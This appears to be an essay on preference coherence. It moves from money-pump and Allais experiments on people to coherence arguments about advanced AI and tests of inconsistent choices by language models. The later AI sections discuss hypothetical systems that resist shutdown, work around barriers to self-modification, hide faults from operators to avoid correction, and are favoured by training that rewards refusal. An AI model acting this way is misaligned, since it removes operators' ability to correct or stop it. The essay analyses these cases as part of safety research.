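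Some later experiments suggest that people do learn a general rule. In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001) used a money pump on some choices, then asked about hypothetical ones with outcomes such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became more consistent even on the hypothetical choices, where they couldn't lose money, mainly by putting lower values on the long shots. Cherry and Shogren later got similar results by teaching people about money pumps with imaginary examples instead of taking their money. Loomes and colleagues report that such lessons also tended to lower the values people put on unlikely prizes in settings where they made no choice between bets that those values could contradict.

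So people learned more from the pump than to avoid a particular trader. They might have become wary of long shots in general, or realised that they had been overpricing them. Evidence from outside the pump experiments supports the second explanation: Tversky and colleagues' participants usually chose a sure sum over the long shot even when the sum was less than the price they had put on it. If pumped participants cut their prices for long shots, they are at least changing the answer that most often conflicts with people's own choices.

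Kim and Hoffman (2015), in *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, eliminated reversals without using a money pump. They used Grether and Plott's design but let participants watch the lotteries played out before deciding. Nobody was exploiting the participants, so they weren't just learning to defend themselves against a trader. It seems more likely that they had misjudged what the lotteries were worth to them, though repeatedly watching a long shot lose might also put someone off it.

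Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, proved that an agent can be invulnerable to money pumps while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. This is true even if the agent also meets a requirement they call maximal opportunism. They had to add two more conditions to that requirement to derive choices that follow a single ranking and satisfy the sure-thing principle.

Someone can be immune to money pumps without having coherent preferences. Suppose her preferences are cyclic, but she refuses to take back anything she has traded away. She holds A, pays a penny to swap it for C, and pays another to swap C for B. When the trader offers her A again, she refuses, although she prefers A to B. She is two pence poorer and may not like what she ends up with, but the trader can't complete the cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* contains objections to a related defence, on which a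 rational agent avoids pumps by sticking to a plan. Those objections concern whether such a policy is rational, but people can follow it even if it isn't.

An experimenter who sees only that someone has stopped losing money therefore can't tell whether her preferences have changed. Direct choices would be more informative. Before any trading, the experimenter could offer her the long shot against a range of sure sums and find the amount at which she switches. Suppose she switches at $3.60 but prices the bet at $5. If the pump then leads her to lower her price to about $3.60, she has probably corrected a mistake. If she cuts it to $2, or keeps it at $5 and starts choosing the long shot over the safer bet, she may only have found a way to stop the trader.

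## Asking people whether their inconsistent choices were mistakes

An experimenter can also show people that their choices conflict and ask whether they want to change any of them. Leonard Savage did this to himself. At a conference in Paris in 1952, Allais presented him with gambles like those in the Allais paradox, and Savage made choices that violated his own sure-thing principle.

Savage later reconsidered his choices. By his principle, only balls 1–11 in Allais's urn should matter, and on those balls both choices are between 100 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of 500 million. Savage preferred the certain money, so he kept his first choice, reversed his second, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". The principle required him to change one of his choices, but reversing the first instead would have satisfied it equally well.

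### Reading both sides of the argument

Savage had a theory to defend, so later researchers asked other people whether their inconsistent choices were mistakes. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business people problems like Allais's, then showed them two written answers, supposedly from other participants, one defending Allais's choices and the other defending those Savage recommended. Participants said which answer they agreed with, and MacCrimmon then interviewed them. They moved towards Savage's position in the interviews, but MacCrimmon may have been arguing for Savage's axioms when he explained them.

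In 1974 Slovic and Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Each of their 29 participants first read an argument against their initial choices: Allais's if they had satisfied the principle, Savage's if they had violated it. In the second round, 17 still chose as Allais would. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, take this as evidence against defending the principle as a standard that people break only by mistake.

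Slovic and Tversky's gambles were hypothetical. Humphrey and Kruse recently repeated the test with 147 people and real money:

| First choices | Argument they read | People | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied the principle | Allais's | 87 | 33 |
| Violated the principle | Savage's | 60 | 32 |

Before reading an argument, 60 people violated the principle, and afterwards 61 did. If about half of the violations were mistakes, as we might conclude from the second row alone, then by the same standard more than a third of the people who satisfied the principle had also made a mistake.

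The arguments changed which violations people made. At first, violations in Allais's direction were about as common as violations in the opposite direction, in which someone takes the risky option first and then the safer one. Afterwards, 50 people made Allais's choices and only 11 made the opposite ones. There is no well-known argument for the opposite choices, and most people who had made them gave them up.

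### Paying people to choose their axioms

People in these experiments heard about an axiom only after they had made their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, instead began by asking 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, which axioms they wanted their choices to obey. To give participants a reason to answer honestly, the researchers offered to use each axiom to make a choice for them.

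For transitivity, the screen showed three coloured circles standing for gambles. If a participant accepted the rule and then chose A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C for her. She didn't know what the gambles were when she decided whether to accept, only that prizes would be between $0 and $30. If this decision was later drawn for payment, she made the first two choices herself, and also the third if she had declined the rule. Someone who thought she might sometimes want C over A despite her first two choices therefore had a reason to decline.

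Participants considered six axioms, the opposite of each axiom, and six meaningless rules. Under the opposite of transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C would choose C over A. About 85% of participants accepted a typical axiom, and about 10% accepted a typical opposite. For transitivity, the figures were 83% and 11%.

Participants then made 33 choices among gambles that had produced violations in earlier experiments. Accepting an axiom didn't help people follow it. Those who had accepted an axiom violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had declined it, a difference that could be due to chance.

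Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each participant every conflict between her choices and a rule she had accepted. The screen showed the rule beside the choices, matched each gamble to a coloured circle, and explained which choice would have followed the rule. She could change her choices, give up the rule, do both, or change nothing, and any of these decisions might be drawn for payment.

| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the axiom | Changed nothing |
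|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Contraction property | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the remaining cases, people did both or changed their choices without removing the conflict. Consistency means choosing the same way when the same question comes up again. Dominance means taking a gamble if, for any given amount, it gives a better chance of winning more than that amount. Branch independence is close to the sure-thing principle.

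### How to read each response

The conflict screen treated a gamble as the same option whichever gamble it was paired with. A participant who changed a choice to fit transitivity accepted that description. If she had cared which gamble she was turning down, as Maurice cares about turning down the mountains, she would have had a good reason to give up the rule instead. People gave up transitivity in only 5% of the conflicts. To call the original choices coherent over richer outcomes, we would have to assume that most of these people had a concern they didn't act on when they had the chance.

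However, these conflicts may not have been much like Tversky's cycles. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) note that in two of the three sets of gambles used to test transitivity, one option was clearly better than the others. Violations there probably came from inattention, and people are likely to correct a slip when it is pointed out. Someone who chooses in cycles because of how she weighs prizes against odds might respond differently.

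Giving up an axiom is harder to interpret. The participant may care about something the description of the outcomes leaves out, such as regret. She may regard the outcomes as the same and still not want to follow transitivity, or she may have misunderstood the rule when she accepted it. Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't offer "these are different outcomes for me" as an answer. An experimenter could separate the first possibility from the others by asking the participant to rank the outcomes she says are different, which is Dreier's test.

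People who changed nothing may have been tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts unchanged the first time they faced one for a given axiom and 40% the last time. That difference could be due to chance, but the share rose from 33% to 65% in another version of the experiment, where declining a rule cost $1, so people accepted more rules and had more conflicts to review. Nielsen and Rehbeck also mention a more principled reason for changing nothing, which is that someone can accept a rule in general but want to make an exception.

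### Pressure to agree with the rule

Participants might accept an axiom because they think the experimenter wants them to. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite rules partly to check this, since someone who just wants to be agreeable should accept those too. Few people accepted them, but when their choices conflicted with an opposite rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 20% of the 124 cases. Some of the revisions towards the real axioms may be the same kind of obedience.

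Bayle and colleagues therefore compared each axiom with its own opposite, giving equal weight to each person who had violated a rule. People were clearly more likely to revise towards the axiom than towards its opposite only for transitivity and the contraction property. For some of the other axioms, there was too little evidence to expect a clear result. For example, there were only seven conflicts with the opposite of consistency.

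Nielsen and Rehbeck tested the independence axiom again online with 500 people. When people's choices conflicted with the axiom, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time. They changed their choices to fit the opposite of the axiom just as often, so the revisions can't show that they regarded violations of independence as errors. Bayle and colleagues go further and suggest that people who violate independence are rejecting it. But they also suggest that the axiom may be too complicated for people to recognise when they violate it, in which case leaving a choice unchanged isn't a rejection.

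Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the contraction property. People still favored the axiom over its opposite, with 78% accepting the axiom and 51% accepting the opposite. But those who had accepted and violated the axiom corrected an average of only 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, the corresponding figures were 71% and 17%.

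The opposite rules also create a problem, because a sensible rule may look more attractive beside an absurd one. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) removed the opposite rules and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. They found that 68% of participants accepted transitivity. The absence of the opposite rules may explain only part of the drop from 83%, because they changed other things as well and their participants were at a different university.

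Pressure from the experimenter can't fully explain why people revise their choices, though. Herweg and colleagues review several experiments in which people reconsidered their choices without hearing about any axiom, and report that the choices tended to become more consistent with expected utility theory.

### People who stood by their choices

Herweg and colleagues also gave people better reasons to violate the axioms. Their gambles for testing transitivity resembled the long shot, safer bet and sure sum from regret theory, and a table showed participants what each gamble would pay in each state. At the end, all 237 participants reviewed their choices grouped by axiom, whether or not there was a conflict.

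Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if the participant ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional, and for transitivity the figure was 73%.

Much of the apparent contradiction with Nielsen and Rehbeck's result comes from which participants each study counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people to resolve a conflict only if they had accepted the axiom at the start. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction, the intentional share for transitivity fell from 73% to 43%, close to an even split.

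Neither way of counting is ideal. Nielsen and Rehbeck's count leaves out the people most likely to reject an axiom. Herweg and colleagues' count of intentional violators includes people who declined an axiom at the start, broke it, and didn't revise their choices. Such a person might have declined transitivity only because she expected to choose well without help, and then not bothered to revise. The more convincing cases are people who accepted an axiom, saw that their own choices broke it, and gave up the axiom. Across all four axioms in the experiment, the participant had changed her answer about the axiom in 29% of the intentional cases.

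Even these people may not have been avoiding regret. Herweg and colleagues showed the same gambles to another 112 people without indicating which prizes went together, so this group couldn't tell what they would miss in each state. If regret caused the cycles, this group should have had fewer of them. Instead, 45% violated transitivity at least once, compared with 28% of those who could compare the prizes, and 83% of the clear cases were intentional. So people can persist in violating transitivity even when regret, the most obvious addition to the description of the outcomes, doesn't seem to apply.

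### Reasons and preferences formed afterwards

Asking people for their reasons may not reveal what they cared about, because people can approve of reasons that have little to do with how they choose. In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky asked 39 new people to rate Allais's and Savage's arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but mostly chose in line with Savage's. MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found something similar in 1979, when they asked 19 people to rate general rules for choosing. Ten of them had satisfied expected utility theory in every problem of one type, yet on average they rated its rules lower than a rule that favours certainty.

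If someone defends her cyclic choices by mentioning regret, we need evidence that regret affected those choices and isn't just an explanation she finds appealing. The same caution applies when someone says her choice was a mistake.

A revision might also create a preference instead of revealing one. A participant in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment wrote that the choices that broke the rule "were the ones that troubled me most to choose", and switched them all to what the rule would pick. If the participant had no settled preference between those gambles, they may have used the rule as a tie-breaker. In the same experiment, people with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 36% of conflicts and gave up the axiom in 17%. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. If people changed their choices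 mainly because they recognised an error, we might expect the more reflective people to change them more often.

In a cycle, it is also unclear which choice was wrong. Someone who has chosen A over B, B over C, and C over A can satisfy transitivity by reversing any one of them. If she had a settled ranking all along, she should reverse the choice that conflicts with it, and do so again if she faces the same cycle after forgetting her answer. If she only wants her choices to be consistent, she might reverse a different one each time. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people resolve each conflict only once, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

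## The twitching agent and coherence arguments about AI

An experimenter who finds a cycle in someone's choices can show it to her and ask whether she stands by those choices. Nobody can ask an AI system that doesn't exist yet, so some writers have instead tried to predict how advanced AI will behave from the disadvantages of incoherence.

### From a chess robot to a general argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that an AI able to improve itself would come to maximise expected utility, whatever its original design. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a short talk he gave in March 2008, sets out the steps. A system with cyclic preferences wastes time and energy going in circles. Rivals have a reason to look for such weaknesses, so markets and natural selection make agents more rational. But these pressures correct only weaknesses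 that somebody is currently exploiting. An AI that examines its own code can look for weaknesses nobody has found yet, and Omohundro expected it to remove all those it could fix without using too many resources.

His example was a robot built to play chess. Like the chess-playing AI that Bales describes, it would resist being switched off. If its designers tried to stop it from changing its own code, it would look for a way around the barrier.

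Yudkowsky later gave a more general version of the argument, which Ngo quotes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. If a kind of incoherence makes an agent do worse and is simple enough for people to predict, any process strong enough to produce a highly capable agent should already have removed it. So we shouldn't expect to be able to name in advance any particular way such an agent will be incoherent.

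In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky shows that incoherence can leave someone worse off even when no money is involved. Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange. If she values apples at all, she would have done better to keep what she had, however much she likes oranges. Yudkowsky calls a strategy like hers dominated, because another available strategy does strictly better.

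In Yudkowsky's version of the Allais paradox, people choose $1 million for certain over a 90% chance of $5 million, but choose a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with a coin toss added. Before the toss, someone with these preferences will pay a penny to swap the $1 million for the chance of $5 million. If she wins the toss, she will pay another penny to swap back. She might give the familiar redescription of her choices, that she also values the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky agrees that the feeling is worth something, but doubts that a minute of it is a good reason to give up the chance of another $4 million. He also thinks that valuing certainty can't fit into expected utility theory. That seems too strong, because a theorist can include what the person expected in the description of each outcome, as Bell did for disappointment.

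### Will advanced AI be impossible to exploit?

As Bales reconstructs it, the coherence argument has three premises: that violating the axioms makes an agent exploitable, that advanced AI won't be exploitable, and that knowing an AI acts as if it were maximising expected utility helps us predict its behaviour. He thinks all three are false, but that weaker versions may be worth defending.

The first premise fails for continuity. Suppose an AI treats some catastrophe as infinitely bad. It will pay a penny to avoid a 1% chance of the catastrophe, or even a one-in-a-trillion chance. This violates continuity, but it doesn't guarantee the AI a loss, because each penny buys a reduction in risk that the AI wants. Bales suggests that theorists could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption or use a formal model without it.

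The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a separate objection about completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo, and adding €100 to either salary wouldn't change that. The agent isn't indifferent, because if it were, the extra €100 would decide the matter. Its preferences have a gap, so no utility function can represent them. A trader might persuade it to swap Lisbon with the extra €100 for Oslo, and then Oslo for Lisbon without the €100, leaving it with the same job for less money. But the agent can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley argues that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming. If he is right, an agent can be safe from exploitation without maximising expected utility.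 Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model behaviour. Thornley has since proposed creating such gaps deliberately, by training AI agents to have no preference between shutting down sooner and shutting down later.

Bales doubts the second premise partly because successful institutions can be exploitable. Companies compete in harsh markets, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, as in Condorcet's paradox. Exploitable preferences harm an agent only if somebody knows about them, wants to take advantage and can offer the right trades. Satisfying the axioms also wouldn't protect an AI from ordinary fraud, which works by giving the victim false information.

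Coherence also has drawbacks. Making an AI's preferences transitive takes effort that developers could use to make it better at its job. Finding the option with the highest expected utility can take an impractical amount of computation unless the agent describes the world coarsely. An AI designing its own successor might also object to a coherent one. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the successor is the same except that it prefers A to C. The successor would pay to give up C and get A, which the first AI would consider a change for the worse.

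Bales concludes that complete immunity probably isn't worth what it takes to achieve. He thinks it more plausible that development will push AI towards approximate coherence, especially in situations it often meets or where exploitation is a serious risk.

### A robot that only twitches

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah attacked the third premise. Imagine a robot that does nothing but twitch. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does next, given everything that has happened so far. For any complete history h, define:

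u(h) = 1 if every action the robot takes in h is the one its policy selects

u(h) = 0 otherwise

Whatever the robot does, it produces a history with utility 1, and no other behaviour could do better, so it maximises expected utility. The utility function is trivial, and is built in the same way as the one that made Maurice's choices coherent by labelling each option with its menu.

Shah's own version gave the robot a point for each correct action, which works only if the robot runs forever. Suppose twitching on the tenth turn would break the robot, but holding still on that turn would let it twitch for another ninety. It scores 10 by twitching every time but could score 99 by holding still once, so it isn't maximising its score. Scoring the history as a whole avoids this problem.

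The twitching robot doesn't gather resources or resist shutdown, so if it maximises expected utility, knowing that an AI maximises expected utility isn't enough to show that the AI will do either. Shah concluded that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour (roughly, consistently acting to make certain results more likely). He didn't conclude that advanced AI would lack goals. People might build AI with goals because they want it to get things done, but that prediction is about people and doesn't follow from the axioms.

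### Three rooms and six dollars

How much the axioms rule out depends on what we assign utilities to. In one example, a kitchen, a library and a study form a loop. An agent starts in the kitchen with $6 and has six turns. On each turn, it can stay where it is for free or pay $1 to move to the next room. One agent goes round twice and finishes in the kitchen with $0. Another goes round once, then stays in the kitchen and finishes with $3.

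Suppose first that utility depends only on the final room and the money left. Both agents could have finished in the kitchen with $6 by never moving. If they prefer more money to less, neither is maximising utility. We need that assumption because a utility function that gives 1 to being in the kitchen with no money, and 0 to everything else, would explain the first agent's behaviour.

Now suppose that utility attaches to state-action pairs, such as being in the library and moving on, and that the agent adds up these utilities over its six turns. The first agent is easy to explain. If moving is worth 1 and staying is worth 0, going round twice scores 6, the highest possible total. The second agent is harder. Let m be the total utility of one trip round the loop, and s the utility of staying in the kitchen for one turn. The totals are:

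- two trips: 2m
- one trip, then staying: m + 3s
- never moving: 6s

The middle total is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both. The second agent's behaviour makes sense only if it is indifferent among all three.

Describing the states in more detail removes this restriction. If the state includes the time, the agent can like moving from the kitchen on turn 1 and staying there on turn 4. Bales uses the same method to defend an agent that pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. The agent may value a carrot above a banana at one time and an apple above a carrot at the next.

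Finally, if utility attaches to whole histories, we can give 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else.

| Utility attaches to | Two trips | One trip, then staying |
|---|---|---|
| Final room and money, with more money better | Can't be explained | Can't be explained |
| Room and action | Explained if it likes moving | Explained only by indifference |
| Whole history | Explained | Explained |

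Some useful descriptions fall between these and let the past matter without making all behavior count as coherent. Suppose utility depends on the final room, the money left and whether the agent has visited the library. One trip can now make sense, because the agent may think seeing the library is worth $3. A second trip still can't, because it costs another $3 and the agent has already seen the library.

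### The preferences inside the agent

Grace accepts that no behaviour is strictly incompatible with maximising expected utility, but she points out that predictions are about what is likely. A machine could care only about producing one exact series of twitches, but that doesn't make such a machine a likely result of taking one with more ordinary preferences and making it more coherent.

Grace also argues that coherence depends on the preferences an agent really has. The twitching creature, which she calls Alex, may have conflicting wants. If Alex can notice the conflict, cares about it and is able to change, it has a reason to do so, even though an observer could have described its twitching as coherent. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim, and neither will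 give way. Both cars are still, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually.

Her more realistic example is an AI assistant that buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. We could explain these choices by supposing that it likes saying yes to salespeople. But if it really wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these aims differently in different comparisons, it has a reason to change.

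Grace guesses that agents which become more coherent usually turn into less conflicted versions of themselves. Suppose an agent values a red ball inconsistently, at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls. It is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start valuing one particular sequence of trades. It then wastes less effort undoing its own work, so it gets better at achieving what it wants. She therefore expects coherence pressure to make agents more goal-directed on average, though she doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is.

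Grace's reply is convincing for an AI that has something like preferences separate from its behaviour. If an AI has only tendencies to act in certain ways, she accepts that coherence arguments may not apply to it directly. Its makers might still want to correct behaviour that wastes their money.

Another reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, grants that every object maximises some utility function, but argues that an agent will seem goal-directed to anyone who finds it helpful to model the agent as a utility maximiser. For example, someone who models a chess program as maximising its chance of winning can predict that it will beat a beginner without being able to predict its moves. The trivial utility function that fits an erratic robot doesn't help in this way, because an observer has to know the robot's movements already to write the function down.

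### Deciding what counts as a resource

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that coherence theorems have content once we decide independently what counts as a resource. For example, a biologist studying a bacterium that swims in search of food can treat energy as the resource and ask whether the bacterium could have found as much food while using less energy. If so, the claim that the bacterium behaves coherently is false. The claim becomes empty only if we assume the bacterium can value every detail of its path.

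One of Yudkowsky's examples shows how this works. A hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as possible and cares about money only as a means of doing so. He can buy a dialysis machine for $100,000, which will save three lives, or pay $1 million for a liver transplant that will save one. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could save more lives for less money. Unless he can rearrange his spending to save more lives, his choices will look roughly as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he never thinks of one. (The match isn't exact, because some good options may cost more than he has left.)

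Shah largely agreed with Wentworth. He objected to arguments that assume only that an AI is intelligent or coherent, and treating money only as a means is an additional assumption. In the three-room house, this means assuming that the agent wants money and doesn't enjoy the walk. Such an assumption is often reasonable, but it requires some knowledge of the agent.

Ngo is more doubtful about applying coherence to real behaviour. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern preferences at a single time, including preferences about choices the agent will never face. But observers see actions spread over time, during which an agent's preferences may change. No set of actions is incoherent if outcomes are whole courses of events, but if outcomes are states of the world at a moment, the theory rules out reasonable goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for the next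 thousand years. The state of the world in the final year may contain no evidence of whether this happened. In an example Ngo credits to Shah, a musician wants to play a whole song, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest.

Ngo concludes that it would be better to drop formal coherence as a predictor and use the openly informal idea of goal-directedness instead. He later added that he was no longer confident that his two definitions of coherence were useful, though he stood by the general argument. The house example suggests a less drastic response. A theorist with good reason to think that an agent cares about part of its history, such as having seen the library, can include that part in the description of outcomes and could still find the agent incoherent.

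Bales takes a similar view of the third premise. Predicting an AI's behaviour requires limits on the utility functions and beliefs it might have, because strange enough beliefs can also explain any behaviour. Some limits could come from studying current AI, if future systems will be recognisable descendants of it. Others could come from the idea that an AI will probably have a fairly simple utility function, since a complicated one is harder to compute with. But simplicity alone wouldn't exclude a robot that always twitches in the same way, because "always twitch" is a very simple rule.

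These limits make the argument informative but remove much of its appeal, since it had seemed to predict the behaviour of unfamiliar systems from very little information. Bales notes that once we know enough about an AI's goals to apply expected utility theory, that knowledge may be more useful than the theory. He recommends using several models together, including game theory and less formal accounts of goals.

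### A coherent agent that accepts shutdown

An AI is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down. Omohundro's chess robot isn't, because it cares only about chess. But an agent's utility function can also include how it treats its operators. For example:

u(h) = games won in h − 10,000 × shutdown requests disobeyed in h

Suppose the operators ask a robot with this function to shut down, and it expects to win another 1,000 games if it refuses. Refusing would change its utility by 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000, so it shuts down. If it ranks uncertain prospects by the expected value of this function, its preferences satisfy all four axioms. Ngo mentions Eric Drexler's related proposal for AI services with limits on their time and resources. A single state of the world can't show whether a service kept within its limits.

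Designing such a function is difficult. This robot would disobey if it expected to win more than 10,000 further games. It also has a reason to prevent its operators from asking, because if it can hide a fault from them, it may win the 1,000 games without disobeying. The designers would also have to define and penalise deception and interference. But these are difficulties in giving an AI the right preferences, and an AI with those preferences could still be coherent.

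### Whether training would produce such an agent

Yudkowsky has recently answered the objection about histories by appealing to how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a developer grades what a model does and adjusts the model so that it does more of what earned high grades. If the grades depend on later results, going round in circles will earn lower grades. Training should therefore remove a preference for wasteful loops, even though a utility function over histories could include such a preference. Yudkowsky thinks natural selection has had a similar effect on animals, which mostly behave as if they rank the things they want.

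A critic in the same exchange replied that this supplies the assumption Shah said was missing, that the AI will care about results. The critic considers the assumption very plausible, partly because developers already train models heavily on tasks with results they can check. But it isn't inevitable, and the critic thinks that matters for attempts to make AI safe. In a pretend stock market, for example, easy profits would go untaken if every pupil in a class would rather make the prices show funny numbers than finish with the most money. Another participant answered that those pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to traders who behaved coherently. That answer holds only if some traders want to make money.

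Within about a year of his original post, Shah became more inclined to expect goal-directed AI. He had come to think that reinforcement learning was more likely to produce very capable systems than he had first believed.

Yudkowsky's reply is strong against the twitching robot and against an agent that keeps paying to walk round the same three rooms, because few developers would reward either. It is weaker against an obedient agent, because developers can reward obedience. If they grade the whole record of what a model did, they can mark the model down for ignoring a shutdown request as easily as for wasting money.

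However, the grading has to cover requests to shut down and reward obeying them. If nobody asks the chess robot to shut down during training, a robot that cares only about winning and one that also cares about obeying may earn identical grades, so the grades alone won't make training favour the obedient one. If the operators do ask, but the grade depends only on games won, training will favour the robot that refuses and keeps playing.

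## Inconsistent choices by language models

Researchers can already look for cycles in the choices of language models. Models are convenient subjects because each question can be asked in a new conversation with no record of the others, while a person who hears the same question twenty times gets bored or remembers her earlier answers. In these experiments, "preference" means revealed preference, a pattern in the model's answers, whether or not the model wants anything.

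### Fitting one ranking to a model's answers

In a typical experiment, researchers write a list of outcomes and ask a model to choose between two of them. They repeat this for many pairs, several times each, and swap which option comes first. Then they fit a random utility model, which gives every outcome a score. In the Bradley–Terry version, the probability of choosing i over j depends only on the difference between their scores:

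P(i, j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

If x, y and z have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the language model should choose x over y 73% of the time, y over z 73%, and x over z 88%. A Thurstonian model is similar but assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. Researchers check the fit by predicting the answers to pairs they left out when estimating the scores.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model to language models' choices and concluded that the language models have coherent preferences. They also found that larger models' choices agree more closely with the fitted utilities, according to the summary in *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026). This would support the idea that AI becomes more coherent as it becomes more capable.

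*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reproduced the basic result with seven models. The outcomes were policies, or lives saved among people of a given religion or nationality or among animals of a given species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. A model that prefers a treatment that eases a disease to a new library should also prefer a cure for the disease to the library. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes. A comparison passed if the model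 never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

| | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

These figures exaggerate how often the models had conflicting preferences, because each model made each choice 20 times and a drop from ten choices to nine at any step was enough to fail. But all three models took the same test, and the largest did worse than the middle one. Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answered helped more than size did. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites this experiment as a reason to regard the strength of Mazeika and colleagues' finding as contested.

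### Preferences that don't work as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman also asked whether the fitted utilities affect anything besides answers to more questions of the same type. They had each model write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked high and another for an outcome it had ranked low. Three other language models then judged the two entries without knowing which was which.

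| Comparison | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well against not urging it | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Promising a preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Urging the model to do well clearly improved the writing in 25 of them, so the models could write better and the judges could tell. The writing got worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, so the models were not ignoring the outcome.

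This is good evidence that the fitted utilities don't motivate effort in writing. They may still matter for other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and which requests they refused. Developers may also have trained models to work equally hard for any harmless purpose, whatever their preferences. But the result weakens the inference that a model whose choices fit a utility function will act to bring about what it ranks highly, which the coherence argument needs.

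### Cycles that a single ranking doesn't explain

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise around one ranking could explain the inconsistent choices of seven models, all with publicly available weights. There were four tasks, each with 50 items and so 1,225 pairs:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should hit, from the Moral Machine experiment
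- which of two US cities has more people
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

Their test uses strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter rule than the one Tversky tested. If a model chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time each, it must choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The Bradley–Terry example passes because 88% is more than 73%. If the model chose x over z only 60% of the time, it would fail, even though its majority choices would still be transitive.

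Chawla and colleagues measured how far each model fell short of this rule, averaged over all sets of three items. Some shortfall is inevitable in a limited number of answers, so they simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the best-fitting single ranking with added noise. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case.

The excess shortfall remained when Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of question wording and order, so variation in wording or order probably did not cause it. They had used four wordings of each question, for instance with and without an instruction to act as a professional comedian, and had shown every pair in both orders with randomly chosen letters as labels.

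They conclude that no single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the choices. But the noise may not be identical for every item. Suppose x, y and z have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The model's evaluations of y and z are almost exact, but its evaluation of x has bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 2. The model then chooses x over y 69% of the time, x over z 84% of the time, and y over z almost always. This breaks the strong rule because the model chooses x over z less often than y over z, even though there is only one ranking. The Thurstonian model in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) allows for this by estimating a separate noise level for each outcome.

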